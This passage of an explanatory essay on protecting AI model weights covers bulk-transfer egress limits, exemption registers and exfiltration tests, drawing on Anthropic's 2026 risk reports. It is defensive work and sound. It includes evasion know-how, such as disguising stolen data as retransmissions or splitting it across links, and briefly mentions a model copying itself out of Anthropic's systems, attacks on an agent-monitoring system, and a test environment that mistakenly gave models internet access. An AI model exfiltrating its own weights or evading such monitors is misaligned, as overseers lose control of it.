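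The developer needs to count retransmitted data separately from the file. Networks lose some packets and senders repeat them, so a loss rate of 0.1% adds about 2 GB to a 2 TB delivery. If the developer counts both in one total, a thief can disguise other data as repeats. The gateway can prevent this by repeating packets only from blocks that have already passed the hash check. It should still log the number of repeats, because a sudden rise could mean a failing link or someone at the site requesting the file twice.

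Hashing data at 12.5 GB a second takes several processor cores, and the gateway gives attackers another target. But its software does much less than a commercial file-transfer product, so the developer can examine it more thoroughly.

Reinforcement learning updates have no fixed size, but the receiving site can check that each update's contents account for its size. In the example, an update is usually 32 GB, so a 40 GB file with the same number of changes needs an explanation.

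At some rented sites, the developer may have only a meter that rounds its readings. A running total helps because random errors tend to cancel out, while stolen data always adds to the total. Suppose each reading is typically off by 1 GB in either direction. Over 120 deliveries in a year, the total would typically be off by about 11 GB (the square root of 120). A thief who hid 1 GB in every delivery would add 120 GB.

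### Slowing the bulk route

The developer could also give the exempt links their own limit, far above the enclave's ordinary cap but low enough to leave time for a response.

| Link speed | One 2 TB copy | Ten sites, one after another | One 14 TB backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 27 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
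| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 31 hours |

Suppose the developer needs 90 minutes to contain a theft, about as long as Anthropic took to deal with the contractors' stolen key. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have copied the whole model an hour before then. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief would have 675 GB, about a third of the model, which probably wouldn't run. But that would be enough time to take all of the 500 GB compressed version, so a developer that serves a compressed model has to set the limit by the compressed size.

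A slower link also needs a longer window, but this doesn't make it more dangerous. A link running at 100 gigabits a second can carry almost four copies of the weights in ten minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, it can carry only 2.25 TB in five hours, so even if the byte limit failed, a thief could add only 250 GB to a genuine delivery.

The limit has to cover all the exempt links together. Otherwise, a thief could send a different tenth of the model over each of ten links at 1 gigabit a second and finish in 27 minutes. Opening one link at a time avoids this, but a release to ten sites then takes almost two days, during which some customers get the new model and others the old one. Many developers might accept this for a monthly release, since it is sensible to try a new model at one site before the others anyway.

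Rollback is harder. If a new model misbehaves and the site has deleted the old one, customers would have to wait 4.4 hours for a replacement over the slow link. Sites can avoid the wait by keeping the previous version, but that adds ten more stored copies to protect. The key service could keep those copies unreadable by withholding their key until the developer orders a rollback. When a fix changes only 1% of the weights, the developer can send the 32 GB of changes in about four minutes.

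A daily backup can't use the slowest link, because each backup would take 31 hours. Daily backups need at least 1.3 gigabits a second, and at that speed the link would always be open. A 10-gigabit link would be open for about three hours a day. The restoration route could have a fast connection that staff leave unplugged until they need it.

If the developer chooses a slower link, hardware should enforce the limit, as the SL5 draft requires for the enclave's own cap. A port that cannot run faster than 1 gigabit a second would be enough.

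### The exception register

For each exempt route, the exception register should record the purpose, the expiry date, how the route has been used, and any controls or logs that the exemption switches off. A reviewer can then track four measures over time.

The simplest measure is the number of exempt routes, which is 16 in the example. It is easy to manipulate, because an engineer could merge ten narrow firewall rules into one broad rule and report a fall from 16 to seven. The register should therefore also count the pairs of machines that each rule allows to connect.

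An exemption's age is the time since someone last approved the route and its purpose. One very old exemption among many new ones may not show in the average age, so the reviewer should ask for the age of the oldest.

Unused permissions include approved deliveries that never happened and routes that have carried nothing for months. Some are harmless, such as those for a cancelled release or a restoration route between tests. The owner should be able to give the reason for each, and the gate should cancel the permission once that reason no longer applies.

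The developer should record two separate measures of time to close: how many days a route stays open after its purpose ends, and how many seconds staff need to shut it during an attack.

Anthropic's 2025 plan to reduce exceptions to its controls, and to measure how promptly it resolved them, gives some support for tracking exemptions in this way. The company also wanted to address risks sooner after they appeared and to automate more of its monitoring of whether safeguards were in place.

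A different exemption at Anthropic later showed that exemptions can last for months. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that until April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

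This exemption was as old as the safeguard, so nobody could have noticed a change when it began. With an expiry date, someone would have had to ask after a month or two whether the vendors still needed it. The equivalent failure for weights would be a firewall rule that lifts the egress limit for a backup server and also stops the meter from counting its traffic. An exempt route needs closer measurement than an ordinary one, and the people who can grant an exemption should not be able to turn off the counters.

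### Tests to ask for

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, already requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The SL5 draft places its bandwidth limit under this control. NIST's guidance suggests closing outside connections except when they are explicitly needed, and comparing traffic with the expected volume. It doesn't specify a test for model weights, so the developer has to design its own.

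| Test | Correct result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless 2 TB file to an unapproved destination | The gateway blocks it before any data leaves | Bytes that escaped, and time until a person responded |
| Use an approval one minute after it expires, or use it twice | The gate refuses | Whether the refusal raised an alarm |
| Change one field of a signed manifest | The gate rejects the signature | Result for each of the fields |
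| Change one block of an approved file | The gateway stops at that block | Bytes sent after the change |
| Add a harmless 1 GB block to a delivery | The gateway refuses it, or the counters reveal it | Time until someone investigated |
| Order a route closed during a delivery | Traffic falls to zero | Seconds from the order to the last byte |

The harmless file should be as large as the model because a small one could pass under the ordinary cap without testing the bulk controls. It should contain random data, which looks like an encrypted file and can't be compressed. The destination can be a cloud account that the developer owns but has never approved. The tester should run the transfer under the real release service's account, since a test account may have different permissions.

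If the outermost layer blocks the file, the test doesn't show whether the layers behind it work. A storage rule could be broken for a year without the developer finding out, because the firewall stopped every test. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test in a copy of the system with one layer switched off at a time.

The drill for closing the route should start with an alarm at night and use whoever is on call. At 100 gigabits a second, a route that takes ten seconds to close lets out another 125 GB. A person who has to find a laptop and log in cannot act in time, so on a fast link the alarm has to close the route automatically. The drill then tests whether the automatic closure works and whether staff can tell a real attack from a fault.

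A few successful tests are weak evidence. If a control fails at random with probability *f*, then:

chance of passing *n* tests in a row = (1 − f)ⁿ

A control that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly tests. With daily tests for a year, a control that fails only 0.8% of the time has about the same chance, so automating the simple tests is worth the effort. This calculation covers only random failures. A skilled attacker looks for cases that nobody tested, which is a reason to hire outside testers as well.

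Outside testers can find vulnerabilities that a developer has missed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's August report, says that a staff member from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

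The developer should also test connections that everyone believes are closed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given Claude models access to the internet. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review past evaluations. The review covered 141,006 runs, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. The letter says Anthropic hadn't fully answered several questions, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

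A reviewer should ask for the raw results, including failures and the dates of repairs. If a developer reports years of tests without a failure, its tests may be too easy.

### What outsiders can learn from Anthropic's 2026 documents

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on model weights. They include egress limits, two-party control, the ban on storing weights outside the company's security perimeter, and a rule that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, so a thief could not use a stolen login from their own computer.

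The report says the egress limits make removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. That phrase gives outsiders a rough idea of the models' size, but the report gives no transfer rate, so they can't work out how long a theft would take. The appendix also doesn't mention a bulk route, though such routes almost certainly exist, because the same report shows three outside cloud platforms serving Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether the storage those platforms use counts as inside the perimeter, or whether the egress limits apply to deliveries to them.

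Anthropic withheld some details of its two-party control, citing public safety. It also withheld all of the preceding appendix, including the title. Readers can't tell whether the missing text about two-party control describes an exemption for automated jobs, a technical detail or something else.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The commentary says that the report lists the same kinds of controls, again ten in total, and that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. At least six controls therefore have qualifications that Anthropic considered too sensitive to publish. One could be that the egress limit does not apply to releases, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this.

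In the August report, Anthropic is more open about the general limits of its security. It says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet defend its weights against sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks. It also expects new computing capacity to widen the attack surface, because the providers that supply it differ in how mature their security is. Bulk transfers will therefore have more destinations, some less well protected than others.

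In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to achieve a "strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 2027. On 19 October, it added physical security at data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. By January 2027, it also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for threats. Records of weight transfers would fit there, though the published goal doesn't mention them.

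The roadmap also shows a change of view on isolated networks. According to a May entry in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), early discussions had left the company sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mostly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity, not the physical security it would also need. Isolated inference sites would still need new weights for each release, so the plan makes the route for delivering them more important.

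Another project in the archive gives some support for exact checks. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and while doing so began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have revealed one extremely rare, harmless fault. Token traffic differs from weight deliveries, but the result suggests a company can check a large volume of internal data closely enough to notice a single error.

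### Who has checked the full versions

Who can see the unredacted version varies between documents. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. They can object if the public version is misleading, but all of them have a formal role in the company or its governance.

Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It made the redacted text available to an internal stress-testing team and to technical employees, said it would give it to some external reviewers, and asked all of them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that METR received an unredacted version and other materials.

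METR's review is only indirect evidence about bulk routes. The sabotage report has an appendix on weight security and considers, among other dangers, a model copying itself out of Anthropic's systems. But it excludes cases that mainly involve people deliberately causing harm, such as an engineer misusing a release account.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the August risk report but had not, according to thezvi, who thought it should request one next time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and on how external reviewers are chosen and what access they get, so an outsider could examine the missing caveats through that process.

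Anthropic's 2025 report also says that outside auditors of the company's early ASL-3 design made "important suggestions". Anthropic holds several security certificates that require audits. Neither fact shows that anyone has tried to send a model-sized file out through a release route.

### The case for redaction

Anthropic says it withholds text from the roadmap mainly to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The second reason is strong for bulk transfers. A thief who knew that the developer tolerated a 3% difference could take 2.9%. Someone who knew a release date would know when extra traffic was least conspicuous, and a list of unresolved exceptions would show where to start. Even naming the six controls that have caveats could help an attacker choose among them.

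A well-designed control should still work when an attacker knows about it. Publishing that routes are closed by default, or that two people must approve each delivery, gives a thief little help. Secrecy matters more for weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, and for details such as names, addresses and times.

Redaction also makes it hard to tell a minor caveat from a serious one, and the developer choosing what to remove has an interest in looking secure. A reasonable compromise is to give the full register and test results to an independent reviewer and publish a few facts that would not help a thief. Those could include the age of the oldest exemption, whether every exempt route has an owner and an expiry date, and when an outsider last tried to send a harmless 2 TB file to an unapproved destination. The developer can publish the result of that test after fixing any fault it revealed.
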